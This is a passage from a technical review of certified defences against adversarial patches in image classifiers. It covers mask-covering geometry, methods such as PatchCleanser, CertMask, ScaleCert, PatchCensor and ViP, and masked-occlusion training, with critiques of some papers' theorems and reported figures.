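For a rectangular patch of known size, the defender applies the covering condition to each axis separately. McCoyd and colleagues also give a method for any other shape the defender knows in advance. They shift the shape by −1, 0 or 1 pixel in each direction and use the union of the nine shifted copies as the mask. More generally, for a stride of s, the mask is the union of s × s shifted copies. For a square patch of width p, this union is a square of width p + s − 1. With a small stride, a mask made this way for a long diagonal scratch hides far less of the image than the rectangle around the scratch would.

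Not knowing the shape costs more. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any rectangle that fills at most 1% of a 224-pixel picture, or 502 pixels. This includes thousands of shapes, from a line one pixel high across the whole picture to a 22 by 22 square. They showed that six rectangles are enough to contain all of them:

5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5

A rectangle at most 5 pixels high fits inside the first. One that is 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide (502 / 6, rounded down), so it fits inside the second. The same reasoning applies to the remaining heights. The defender builds a covering mask set for each of the six and uses all the masks together.

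In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, this lowered PatchCleanser's certified accuracy to 49.8%, from 68.2% for a 1% square. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 92.6% to 82.6%. Thin strips probably cause much of the drop. With six masks along its short side, the 5 by 224 strip needs masks 41 pixels high and as wide as the picture. Each mask hides 18.3% of the picture, more than twice as much as the 64-pixel square mask that covers a patch of twice the area.

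### Two patches

If the attacker has two patches, the defender puts two masks on each copy. If mask A covers the first patch and mask B covers the second, the copy with both masks contains none of the attacker's pixels, and the proof for the strict rule still holds with the pair in place of the single mask. A grid of 36 masks has 630 pairs. The defender doesn't need to add the 36 single masks, because if one mask covers both patches, so does any pair that includes it. Three patches would require 7,140 triples.

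Each masked copy also loses more of the picture, up to 16.3% with two 64-pixel masks. Recovery suffers more, because PatchCleanser has to check combinations of twice as many masks as there are patches, or four masks for two patches. In Xiang and colleagues' test on 500 ImageNet pictures, its certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against one 2% square patch.

HiCert lost much less when Zhou and colleagues tested it against two patches and against one patch of any rectangular shape, using the same methods as Xiang and colleagues. Certified accuracy stayed within 2% of its usual value, and the share of all pictures certified, right or wrong, stayed within 4%. Among pictures with at least one wrong masked prediction, the share certified varied by up to 13%. HiCert also had a "modest increase in false alerts". It can certify a picture and still raise an alert on the clean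 version of it, so some of the harm from hiding more of the picture appears as false alerts instead of lower certified accuracy. The strict rule cannot overlook any disagreement, so it would presumably lose more certified accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues say that CertMask's guarantee extends to several patches if they all fit within the region one mask covers, which amounts to treating them as one larger patch.

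### CertMask and the smallest mask set

In CertMask, published in November 2025, Lyu and colleagues look for the smallest set of masks of a given width that covers every patch position at least a chosen number of times.

1. A mask covers a patch exactly when the patch's centre lies at least half a patch width inside the mask's edges. This leaves an interval of length m − p in which the centre may fall.
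2. In one dimension, covering every patch takes at least ⌈n / (m − p)⌉ masks. Laying the intervals end to end achieves this number.
3. In two dimensions, covering every patch t times takes at least t × ⌈n² / (m − p)²⌉ masks, by comparing areas.
4. Repeating the end-to-end grid t times uses at most twice the minimum.

The first theorem restates the covering condition, and the end-to-end grid does cover every patch. But the second and third theorems are wrong about the minimum number of masks. For a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch and 64-pixel masks, the second theorem gives a minimum of 7 masks per axis and the third gives 49 in all, but the 36 masks listed earlier cover every position. For the six-pixel strip with a 2-pixel patch and 3-pixel masks, the second theorem gives a minimum of six masks, but three are enough.

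The mistake is that the proof requires the intervals to cover the full width n, as though the patch's centre could lie on the picture's border. But Lyu and colleagues assume that the patch is inside the picture, so its centre is always at least half a patch width from the border. That leaves a range of n − p to cover, and 192 / 32 is 6, which agrees with PatchCleanser.

The factor of two in the fourth theorem also fails when the masks are only slightly wider than the patch. With 33-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, the end-to-end grid has 224 masks per axis, or 50,176 in all. A stride of 2 covers the same patch positions with 97 masks per axis, or 9,409 in all. The CertMask grid is still safe in these cases, but it has more masks than it needs.

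### Does it carry over to detection?

A grid of masks that covers every patch position for a recovery scheme also covers them for a detector, because coverage depends only on geometry. CertMask covers each position multiple times for a different purpose, to recover the label by a vote. It classifies every masked copy once and outputs the label if all the copies agree. If they disagree and some label appears exactly t times, it returns that label, on the theory that those are the t copies that hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

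None of the four theorems covers this vote, and it is easy to construct a case where it fails. Suppose every patch position lies under six masks, and the six copies of an attacked picture that hide the patch all get the true label. A seventh mask hides all but a sliver of the patch, and its copy also gets the true label. The true label now has seven votes instead of six, so the rule falls back on the majority, which the attacker controls. The attacker needs no special skill to cause this, since any mask that covers the patch has neighbours that hide most of it.

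Some of Lyu and colleagues' results also look odd for a recovery scheme. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, a 3% patch and 56-pixel masks, they report a certified accuracy of 78.6% when one mask covers each patch and 74.0% when six do. The one-mask setting has the highest figure, even though it leaves only one copy safe from the attacker and so gives a vote almost no reliable evidence. Repeating the same grid six times also gives 78.6%, as expected, because a deterministic classifier gives identical copies identical labels.

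A certification check that only required every masked prediction on the clean picture to be correct would probably produce figures like these. The paper does not spell out its check. If this is the check, it is the same as the strict rule's, and the reported numbers are sound as certified detection but unproven as certified recovery. This would apply to the 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet, which Lyu and colleagues compare with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

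Their results for large patches are harder to accept under either reading. They report a certified accuracy of about 66.8% for patches up to 130 pixels wide, but about 62% for masks 120 pixels wide. Covering a 130-pixel patch takes a mask wider than 120 pixels, and wider masks lowered certified accuracy everywhere else in their tests. They attribute PatchCleanser's decline on large patches to a greater chance that such patches escape its randomised masks, but PatchCleanser's masks form a fixed grid that no patch within the bound can escape.

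Under the strict rule, covering each patch position more than once doesn't help a detector and makes certification harder, because every extra mask adds a prediction that has to be right. CertMask's main advantage over PatchCleanser, using one round of masking instead of two, doesn't help either, because the strict rule already needs only one. For the 2% ImageNet patch, CertMask uses 48-pixel masks that cover each position six times, which takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks by Lyu and colleagues' formula. A PatchCleanser grid with masks of the same width covers each position at least once with 144 masks.

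## Masking pixels, convolutional features or transformer tokens

The masks described so far blank out pixels before the classifier runs, but the proof of the agreement rule requires only that at least one of the predictions the detector compares is the same for the clean picture and the attacked one. In *ViP* (2022), Li, Zhang and Xie prove this in general form. They call a collection of classifiers compatible with an attack if, for every picture and every version of the attack, at least one classifier returns the same label before and after. If all the classifiers in a compatible collection agree on a clean picture, no version of the attack can make them all agree on a different label.

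The theorem holds no matter how the classifier ignores the patch. A designer can mask the patch in the image, in the features a convolutional network computes, or in the tokens fed to a transformer.

### Pixels

Pixel masking works with any classifier, because the detector only has to edit the image and read the predicted label. The defender does not need access to the network's weights, so the classifier can run on someone else's server. Pixel masks can have any shape and any width in whole pixels, while masks on features or tokens can only grow in steps of 8, 16 or 32 pixels, depending on the network.

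Masking pixels is slow because every masked copy needs a full run of the classifier. Changing input pixels changes the results of the layers above, so the detector can reuse almost no computation between copies. Han, Xu and colleagues calculate in *ScaleCert* (2021) how much computation McCoyd and colleagues' detector needs on ImageNet. For a 2% patch, a 34-pixel mask that moves one pixel at a time has 191 positions per axis, so the classifier runs 36,481 times per picture. On a V100, a data-centre graphics card, that takes about 49 seconds, even with the copies processed in parallel.

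Xiang and Mittal also give this as their reason for moving the mask inside the network, and say the older detector can't be applied to images as large as ImageNet's. Their objection applies to masks that move one pixel at a time, and PatchCleanser's later grid of 36 masks avoids it.

A convolutional network's filters also respond to the edges of a grey or black mask as they would to the edges of an object. Huang and colleagues tested pixel masks on a ResNet-50, using 144 mask positions for a 2% patch. The network labelled 80.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but its certified accuracy without extra training was 56.0%.

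### Convolutional features and BagNet

A convolutional network turns a picture into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each entry describes part of the picture with a long list of numbers. The final step combines the entries into one score per label. In PatchGuard++, Xiang and Mittal compute the feature map once and slide the masks over the map instead of the picture.

This is useful only if the patch affects a small part of the map. In ResNet-50, the receptive field of each final entry is larger than the image, so a patch anywhere can alter all 49 entries of the 7 by 7 map, and the only safe mask would hide the whole map. Xiang and Mittal therefore use BagNet-33, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019. It has the general structure of ResNet-50 but replaces most of the 3 by 3 filters with single-pixel ones, so each final entry depends on a square only 33 pixels wide.

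To find how many entries a patch can alter, number the entries along one axis 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let r be the width of the receptive field and s the stride, which here is the distance in pixels between neighbouring fields. Entry k depends on pixels sk to sk + r − 1. A patch p pixels wide that starts at pixel a occupies pixels a to a + p − 1. The field and the patch overlap when

a − r + 1 ≤ sk ≤ a + p − 1

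This range contains p + r − 1 consecutive whole numbers. Each altered entry corresponds to a multiple of s in the range, and there are at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

of those. A window w entries wide therefore always has a position that hides everything the patch altered along that axis.

BagNet-33 halves the resolution three times, which gives a stride of 8. For a 32-pixel patch,

w = ⌈(32 + 33 − 1) / 8⌉ = 64 / 8 = 8

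For a 224-pixel image, the feature map is 24 by 24. An 8 by 8 masking window has 17 positions along each axis, or 289 in all, and at each one it hides 64 of the 576 entries, about 11% of the map.

These windows obey the same covering condition as pixel masks. Entries just outside a window still depend on some of the pixels underneath it, so the window fully hides only a 39-pixel square in the middle. That width is p + s − 1, exactly what a pixel mask needs if it moves 8 pixels at a time. The feature window removes more information than such a mask because the hidden entries also depend on a 25-pixel border on every side of the square, and the remaining entries keep only part of the information about that border.

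The proof carries over because the entries outside the window are identical for the clean and attacked pictures. This requires that no layer before the mask pools information from the whole picture, since such a layer would let the patch affect entries outside the window.

The detector extracts features only once for all 289 windows because it applies the masks after this step, which takes most of the computation. BagNet's final step averages the entries and applies a linear classifier, so each entry adds its own contribution to the score of each label. The detector can therefore get a masked prediction by subtracting the window's contribution from the total. Xiang and Mittal estimate that McCoyd and colleagues' detector needs 100 times as much computation as theirs on CIFAR-10, for nearly the same certified accuracy (77.6% against 76.3% at each detector's best reported setting).

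### The price of a small receptive field

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, PatchGuard++ had a correct-and-silent rate of 60.9% and a certified accuracy of 39.0% at τ = 0.5, where τ is the confidence a masked prediction needs before the detector counts it. The best earlier certified accuracy in Xiang and Mittal's comparison was 26.0%, from their own group's PatchGuard, which uses small receptive fields for certified recovery.

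Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the network. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) reports 76.2% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues list 62.96% for BagNet, the network in PatchGuard++, with alerts ignored. So about 13 points are lost before the detector does anything. Certified accuracy only counts correctly labelled pictures, so no choice of masks or thresholds could raise it above 63%. The other 24 points are pictures that BagNet labels correctly from the whole map, but for which some masked prediction is wrong or not confident enough.

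The results are much better when there are few labels. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, PatchGuard++ had a correct-and-silent rate of 95.3% and a certified accuracy of 92.9% at the same τ and patch size. A 33-pixel piece of a photograph is often enough to tell a church from a fish, but less often enough to tell apart the more than one hundred dog breeds in ImageNet.

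Small objects are also difficult for networks of this type. Huang and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures by how much of the frame the labelled object fills. On the fifth of pictures with the smallest objects, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was 18.7%, while PatchCensor's was 51.0%. PatchGuard certifies recovery, which is harder than detection, so the difference overstates the effect of the receptive field.

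### ScaleCert and the busiest neurons of the early layers

In ScaleCert, Han and colleagues kept an ordinary ResNet-50 and looked for a way to skip most of the pixel masks. The method relies on what they call superficial important neurons, the positions in an early layer with the largest activations. It does not limit the size of receptive fields, although later authors, including Huang and colleagues, group it with the detectors that rely on small ones.

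The idea came from measurements of an attack. Han and colleagues clustered the 200 most active positions in the first layer for pictures with and without an adversarial patch. The positions formed a single cluster in about 75% of the patched pictures, while most clean pictures had three or more. Masking the most concentrated group of active positions raised accuracy on patched pictures by 59 points and lowered it on clean ones by only one. When they trained patches to keep first-layer activity low, the attack's success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.9%.

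Those tests used particular attacks, so they only motivate the design. The detector itself works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the first layer or layers, and add up the activations over all channels at each position.
2. Keep the most active 10% to 20% of positions and set the rest to zero. The later layers receive only what remains.
3. Trace each surviving position back through the layers to the pixels it depends on. Call the union of these pixels R.
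4. Slide a mask two pixels wider than the patch over the picture, and classify a masked copy only if the mask touches R. Merge masks that overlap heavily.
5. Compare the labels.

A mask that misses R does not change the prediction, because pruning has already removed everything that depends on the pixels beneath it. To guarantee this, Han and colleagues set the early features under each mask to the lowest value in the map, so that the mask's edge cannot become one of the most active positions. Skipping the masks that miss R leaves fewer than 100 masked copies. In one test on a 2% patch, 25 masks of 77 pixels took 219 milliseconds per picture and gave a certified accuracy of 56.6%, while 64 masks of 58 pixels took 508 milliseconds and gave 56.0%.

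The main result in Han and colleagues' abstract is that certified accuracy on ImageNet rises from 36.3% with PatchGuard++ to 60.4% with their method, for a 1% patch (about 22 pixels wide). They also report increases from 33.9% to 55.4% for the usual 2% patch and from 31.1% to 52.8% for a 3% patch.

The PatchGuard++ baseline also depends heavily on the confidence threshold τ. For a 2% patch, Xiang and Mittal report 39.0% at τ = 0.5 and 45.4% at τ = 0.3, both higher than the 33.9% in Han and colleagues' comparison. With those figures, ScaleCert's lead shrinks from 21 points to 16 or 10. Its correct-and-silent rate of 58.5% is also higher than the 56.1% of PatchGuard++ at τ = 0.3, so it still comes out ahead.

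### Is ScaleCert's guarantee deterministic?

Han and colleagues prove the usual guarantee for images that ScaleCert certifies. But Zhou and colleagues mark ScaleCert as "not deterministic guarantee" in their list of existing detectors, and give no reason there.

In *ScaleCert*, Han and colleagues concede that their method may fail on "rare examples that violate our assumption", but they do not say which assumption or how rare the examples are. They conclude that their certified accuracy is a lower bound on the real one. That would follow if the method failed to certify some safe images, but not if it certified some unsafe ones.

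The rule for raising an alert also appears to be looser than the proof requires. When a masked prediction disagrees with the prediction on the full picture, the detector looks for a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring masks whose predictions all agree on some other label, since a patch should lie under at least nine masks. If there is no such block, it takes a majority vote among the labels, and may treat the disagreement as noise in a clean picture and not raise an alert.

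This has the same weakness at the edges as McCoyd and colleagues' grid. According to the proof, a patch in the corner produces a block of nine correct predictions, but there may be only one, which could be outvoted. Merging the masks to save time creates the same problem elsewhere in the picture, because one merged mask replaces several that would each have contributed a prediction.

Under the strict agreement rule, the correct-and-silent rate equals certified accuracy, because the detector is silent on a correctly labelled picture exactly when every masked prediction is correct. For a 2% patch, ScaleCert reports a correct-and-silent rate of 58.5% and a certified accuracy of 55.4%. So under the looser rule, the detector stayed silent on about 3% of clean pictures even though some masked prediction was wrong.

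A simple repair seems to be for the detector to raise an alert on any disagreement at run time. The certification procedure already rejects a picture if any masked prediction is wrong, so the certified accuracy should stay at 55.4%, and the correct-and-silent rate would drop to the same figure.

### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares, converts each into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a code for the square's position. ViT-B/16, the model in Huang and colleagues' main tests, turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 14-by-14 grid of tokens, one for each 16-by-16-pixel square. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others, and the network uses it at the end to predict the label.

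The tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, the new value of token i is a weighted average over all tokens j:

new value of i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, and sᵢⱼ scores its relevance to token i. To remove token j, PatchCensor sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity for every token i, so that token j's weight becomes exactly zero and the other weights still add to 1. It does this in every layer for all the tokens under the mask.

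After the first layer, the class token and the other remaining tokens don't depend on what was under the mask. Each later layer combines only the previous layer's outputs, so this stays true in every layer. The final class token is therefore the same for the clean and attacked pictures whenever the mask includes every token the patch touches. The network receives fewer tokens, with position codes indicating where each one belongs, so there is no grey square for it to misread.

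Huang and colleagues chose transformers for this reason. They cite studies that found vision transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks to adversarial patches, but robust when part of the image is missing. A detector that always makes one prediction with the patch masked can use that robustness and avoid the vulnerability. Salman (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, likewise credits improvements in certified recovery to the transformer's ability to handle largely masked images.

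The transformer's disadvantage is that its tokens start mixing in the first layer. A patch can affect every token by the second layer, and from then on a small mask can't remove its influence. The detector therefore has to run all the layers separately for each mask, much as with pixel masks. It can reuse only the conversion of image squares into tokens.

### Counting the windows

A patch 32 pixels wide is exactly as wide as two tokens, but it only touches two tokens per axis if it lines up with the grid. If it starts one pixel later, it covers 15 pixels of one token, all 16 of the next and one pixel of a third. The mask therefore has to be 3 tokens wide. Huang and colleagues give the general formula

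N = ⌈p / 16⌉ + 1

for a patch p pixels wide. The mask slides over the grid one token at a time, which gives 14 − N + 1 positions per axis. For a 2% patch that is 12 per axis, or 144 masks.

For some patch widths, Huang and colleagues' formula slightly overestimates how many tokens a patch can touch. Even if a 33-pixel patch starts on the last pixel of one token, it ends on the last pixel of the second token after it, so it touches at most three tokens across, but the formula gives four. Li and colleagues use ⌈(p − 1) / 16⌉ + 1, which is exact and gives three.

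The 3-token mask is a 48-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time. With a budget of 12 masks per axis, PatchCleanser's formulas also give 48-pixel masks and 144 positions. Token masking's advantage over pixel masking therefore comes from how the network behaves when part of the input is missing, not from the geometry of the masks.

Huang and colleagues give two sets of ImageNet results for ViT-B/16, one for the pretrained model as it is and one for the model after fine-tuning (a little further training) on pictures with randomly chosen regions removed. The mask columns below follow from their formula.

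| Patch width (share of picture) | Mask width in tokens | Number of masks | Tokens hidden by each mask | Certified accuracy, pretrained | Certified accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (0.5%) | 2 | 169 | 2.0% | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| 32 (2.0%) | 3 | 144 | 4.6% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| 48 (4.6%) | 4 | 121 | 8.2% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| 64 (8.2%) | 5 | 100 | 12.8% | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| 80 (12.8%) | 6 | 81 | 18.4% | 50.5% | 55.4% |
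| 96 (18.4%) | 7 | 64 | 25.0% | 44.1% | 50.7% |
| 112 (25.0%) | 8 | 49 | 32.7% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

The pretrained model's clean accuracy is 81.8% for every patch size, because the detector takes its label from the full image and doesn't change the model.

The table also shows why later papers quote different numbers for PatchCensor against a 2% patch. The abstract gives 67.1%, which matches the pretrained result of 67.2% apart from rounding. Huang and colleagues give 69.4% in their comparison with other defences, without saying that this is the fine-tuned model's result. They list it next to a clean accuracy of 81.8%, although the fine-tuned model's clean accuracy is 82.7%.

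Because masks grow by whole tokens, certified accuracy falls in steps as the patch grows. When the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images are enlarged to 224 pixels, a 5 by 5 patch becomes 35 pixels wide and needs a 4-token mask. A 48-pixel patch needs the same masks, so the pretrained model has the same certified accuracy, 84.1%, for both.

Smaller tokens give finer steps but more masks. Huang and colleagues also tried a transformer with 32-pixel tokens, which form only a 7 by 7 grid. A 32-pixel patch then needs a mask 2 tokens wide, which has 36 possible positions. PatchCleanser usually uses the same number of masks, of the same width. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, the model with 32-pixel tokens had about the same certified accuracy as the one with 16-pixel tokens and took much less time. For a 47-pixel patch, though, its mask would be 96 pixels wide, compared with 64 for the 16-pixel tokens,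 and Huang and colleagues recommend the smaller tokens.

Huang and colleagues also compared three sizes of network with 16-pixel tokens. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, had the best certified accuracy and the shortest running time, although the largest, with 304 million, had the highest clean accuracy. They suggest that the smallest model is less overfitted and so copes better with masking. Three networks are a small sample, but the result is evidence against choosing a model on clean accuracy alone.

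The pretrained approach had a much lower certified accuracy on traffic signs than on ImageNet. On GTSRB it reached only 40.9% against a 2% patch, despite a clean accuracy of 97.4%. Huang and colleagues point out that a sign usually fills most of the picture, so nearly every mask hides part of it. Removing 9 tokens may be enough to make a 30 look like an 80. Fine-tuning raised certified accuracy to 70.3% in one set of tests, though another table in the same work lists 83.7%. Robustness to missing tokens is therefore not enough without further training for traffic signs, the application that papers on adversarial patches mention most often.

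### ViP and masked autoencoders

ViP uses the same masks as PatchCensor but removes the masked tokens from the input instead of blocking attention to them. Both operations give the same class token, because a token with zero attention weight contributes nothing. Removing the tokens saves some computation, especially with large masks.

ViP's output rule is also slightly different because it does not classify the complete image. If all the masked predictions agree, it returns their common label, and otherwise it raises an alert.

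Since the masks and the mathematics are so similar, any improvement over PatchCensor has to come mostly from the transformer's weights. Li and colleagues tried two alternatives without fine-tuning either for the task. DeiT is a transformer trained with heavy data augmentation, which means using altered versions of the training pictures. The other model began as a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct pictures with most of their tokens missing. All figures below are for ImageNet with 224-pixel pictures. The masks in the last column are instead vertical bands as high as the picture.

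| Widest patch covered, in pixels | Mask width in tokens | DeiT, square masks | Masked autoencoder, square masks | Masked autoencoder, band masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 75.0% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| 33 | 3 | 71.4% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| 49 | 4 | 67.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% |
| 65 | 5 | 63.2% | 67.2% | 61.6% |
| 81 | 6 | 58.6% | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| 97 | 7 | 53.8% | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| 113 | 8 | 48.4% | 53.4% | 46.7% |

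DeiT's clean accuracy is 81.9%, almost the same as that of PatchCensor's pretrained model, but its certified accuracy is 4 points higher at the usual patch size and 11 points higher at the largest. Networks that are equally accurate on complete images can evidently differ a lot in how they handle missing pieces. The masked autoencoder's clean accuracy is 83.7%. Its certified accuracy of 74.6% against a 2% patch is 7 points higher than PatchCensor's with the pretrained model and 5 points higher than with the fine-tuned one.

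Token masking outperforms the convolutional detectors partly because its networks are better trained. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites ViP among the works showing that transformers certify better than convolutional networks. But ScaleCert fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with about 74% clean accuracy, and PatchGuard++ started from 63%, so their results were bound to be lower than those of a transformer at 84%, wherever the masks were applied.

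### Bands and pairs of patches

The band masks in the last column need fewer runs because a band 3 tokens wide has only 12 positions from left to right, while the square mask has 144. Any patch that fits under the square also fits under one of the bands, whatever its vertical position. Li and colleagues report that, for the smallest patches, the time per picture falls from 0.92 seconds to 0.11.

Each band hides 42 of the 196 tokens, or 21%, compared with 4.6% for the square. Hiding that much would badly hurt a convolutional network that depends on seeing nearly the whole image. The masked autoencoder loses only 4 points of certified accuracy against the 2% patch, and with bands it still does better than PatchCensor's pretrained model does with square masks at every patch size in the table.

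Li and colleagues also apply their theorem to an attacker with two patches. Putting two square masks on each copy would take 10,296 pairs for the 2% patch. They instead use one large window that wraps around the picture, so that a window running off the right side continues on the left, and one running off the bottom continues at the top. On a 14-token axis that wraps around, two patches can never start more than 7 tokens apart. A window of 3 + 7 = 10 tokens can therefore always contain both, and it has only 196 positions.

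That window hides 100 of the 196 tokens. Certified accuracy against two 2% patches is 33.3% with the masked autoencoder and 12.5% with PatchCensor's original transformer. The pairs of smaller masks would hide at most 18 tokens at a time and should certify many more pictures, but they would require more than 50 times as many runs of the transformer.

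## Training the classifier to agree on masked images

A covering mask set guarantees that one masked copy hides the patch, but the classifier still has to label that copy correctly, which high accuracy on full pictures does not ensure. Zhou and colleagues applied the strict rule to two networks on traffic signs, with the same 36 masks and a 16-pixel patch. A ResNet labelled 97.9% of the full pictures correctly, and a transformer pretrained as a masked autoencoder labelled 97.5%. Certified accuracy was 42.8% for the ResNet and 82.2% for the transformer.

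### One wrong copy is enough

With 36 masks, the strict rule certifies a picture only if all 36 masked predictions are correct. Suppose a classifier labels 99% of all masked copies correctly, an average of 0.36 errors per picture. If the errors are concentrated in pictures with all 36 copies wrong, only 1% of pictures fail certification. If no picture has more than one error, 36% fail. So 99% accuracy on masked copies can correspond to a certified accuracy anywhere from 64% to 99%.

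On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the masked autoencoder that Zhou and colleagues used labels 82.5% of unmasked pictures correctly and certifies 69.3%. The 13-point gap comes from pictures that it labels correctly when unmasked but incorrectly under at least one mask. Training on masked copies can raise the certified rate by at most those 13 points, unless it also improves accuracy on unmasked pictures.

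Training lowers a loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label y. If each training picture has a randomly placed mask, training lowers the average loss over masks. Certification depends instead on the highest loss:

L(x) = max over all masks M of −ln p(y | x_M)

If L(x) is below ln 2, about 0.69, the network gives the true label a probability above one half on every masked copy, so every masked prediction is correct and the picture is certified. A low average loss does not guarantee this. If 35 copies have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 3, the average is 0.09, but the network gives the true label a probability of 5% on the last copy and almost certainly gets it wrong.

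### Occluding a random square

McCoyd and colleagues blank out a square at a random position each time a picture comes up in training. This resembles cutout, which Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor proposed in 2017 to improve the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. McCoyd and colleagues also give each 32 by 32 colour picture an extra input channel, with 0 at every hidden pixel and 1 at every visible one. Without this channel, the network can't distinguish a grey mask from a grey object.

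They also replace the network's convolutions with sparsity-invariant ones, which Jonas Uhrig and co-authors proposed in 2017. An ordinary convolutional filter multiplies each pixel in a small window by a weight and adds up the results, so hidden pixels contribute whatever value fills the mask. A sparsity-invariant filter adds up only the visible pixels and rescales the sum. Apart from a constant factor, it computes

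n × (Σ oᵢ wᵢ xᵢ) / (Σ oᵢ) + b

where n is the number of pixels in the window, xᵢ is a pixel, wᵢ its weight, b a constant, and oᵢ is 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one. When every pixel is visible, Σ oᵢ equals n and the filter works as usual.

An ordinary filter that averages nine pixels returns 0.6 in an evenly lit area of brightness 0.6. If a mask sets three of those pixels to zero, the filter returns 0.4, as it would at the edge of something dark. The sparsity-invariant filter still returns 0.6.

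The extra channel and the rescaling don't affect the proof of the agreement rule, because they depend only on the mask's position. When the mask covers the patch, the network still receives the same input from the clean and attacked pictures.

McCoyd and colleagues also trained their networks without occlusion and found the defence "extremely ineffective", though they give no figures. They did not test the extra channel or the special convolutions separately, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

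Occlusion training cost them almost nothing on complete pictures. They report these accuracies, averaged over four training runs:

| Dataset | Trained on complete pictures | Trained on occluded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| MNIST | 99.58% | 99.63% |

The differences are no larger than the variation between runs. But these are small networks on small images, and the CIFAR-10 network has only 600,000 parameters. According to Huang and colleagues, training difficulty is one reason the scheme does not scale to ImageNet.

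### Random cutout on large pictures

PatchCleanser uses a simpler form of occlusion training, with no extra channel or special layers. Xiang and colleagues take a standard pretrained network and train it further on 224-pixel pictures with two 128-pixel masks at random positions. Each mask can hide a third of the picture, four times as much as the 64-pixel masks they use to certify against a 2% patch, though some hang over the edge and hide less. They train with two masks because PatchCleanser's certificate requires correct predictions with any two masks on the picture.

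Random positions cost almost nothing to generate, and the method works with any architecture. Xiang and colleagues treat it as an optional step.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that random cutout improves PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, but does not say by how much. PatchCensor's results better indicate the gain for a detector. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer on pictures with random regions removed, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 2 points for a 2% patch and by 8.5 points for a 25% patch. On traffic signs, the gain for a 2% patch was 29 points. This kind of training helps more when the masks are wider, presumably because a network trained on complete pictures has had no practice with so much of the image missing.

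### Searching for the worst masks

Saha and colleagues looked at the masked copies that PatchCleanser's network misclassifies. In some, the masks hide the object completely. In others, much of the object is visible and a person would classify it correctly. Better training might fix errors of the second kind.

They therefore train on the masks that certification will use, and for each picture they pick the ones that give the highest loss. Their main tests use a 3% patch, 39 pixels wide, and either 9 masks of 100 pixels or 36 masks of 69 pixels. The 36 masks give 666 combinations of one or two masks, so an exhaustive search would run the network 666 times for every picture in every pass through the training data. Their method, Greedy Cutout, picks the two masks one at a time:

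1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks and keep the mask with the highest loss.
2. Leave that mask in place, add each of the other 35 in turn, and keep the pair with the highest loss.
3. Train the network to give the true label for the picture with both masks on it.

This search takes 71 runs. A second version needs only 26 because it uses both mask sizes. Four small masks exactly cover one large mask, so the search tries the 9 large masks, then the 4 small ones inside the worst of them, and repeats this for the second mask. The classifier then trains on two copies of the picture, one with two large masks and one with two small ones.

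A greedy search can miss the worst pair of masks. If a picture shows a dog's head and tail, and either is enough to identify the dog, no single mask raises the loss by much. The search may then place the first mask somewhere unimportant and never try covering the head and tail together. This seems to matter little in practice. The table gives certified accuracy for a ResNet with the 36 masks and the number of extra network runs per training picture.

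| Masks used in training | Extra runs | ImageNet, 3% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cutout, as in PatchCleanser | 0 | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| Random choice of certification masks | 0 | 50.3% | 77.1% |
| Masks over the most influential region | 4 | 51.1% | 79.6% |
| Greedy search, 9 large masks | 17 | 55.0% | 84.1% |
| Greedy search, both sizes | 26 | 56.6% | 84.3% |
| Greedy search, 36 small masks | 71 | 57.6% | 84.9% |
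| Exhaustive search, 9 large masks | 45 | 54.9% | 84.0% |
| Exhaustive search, 36 small masks | 666 | not run | 85.1% |

Training on randomly chosen certification masks works no better than ordinary cutout, so the benefit comes from choosing difficult masks. The third method uses Grad-CAM, a tool that maps each region's influence on the prediction, to find and hide the most influential part of the picture, but this isn't enough. Saha and colleagues suspect that the long straight edges of the masks also cause errors, which a map of the unmasked picture cannot predict.

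With a vision transformer on ImageNet, the 26-run search raised certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3%. Clean accuracy, measured on PatchCleanser's final output, fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. The gain in certified accuracy was 1.9 points for a 2% patch and only 0.4 for a 1% patch. It was larger on some other datasets, such as SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the transformer's certified accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.8%.

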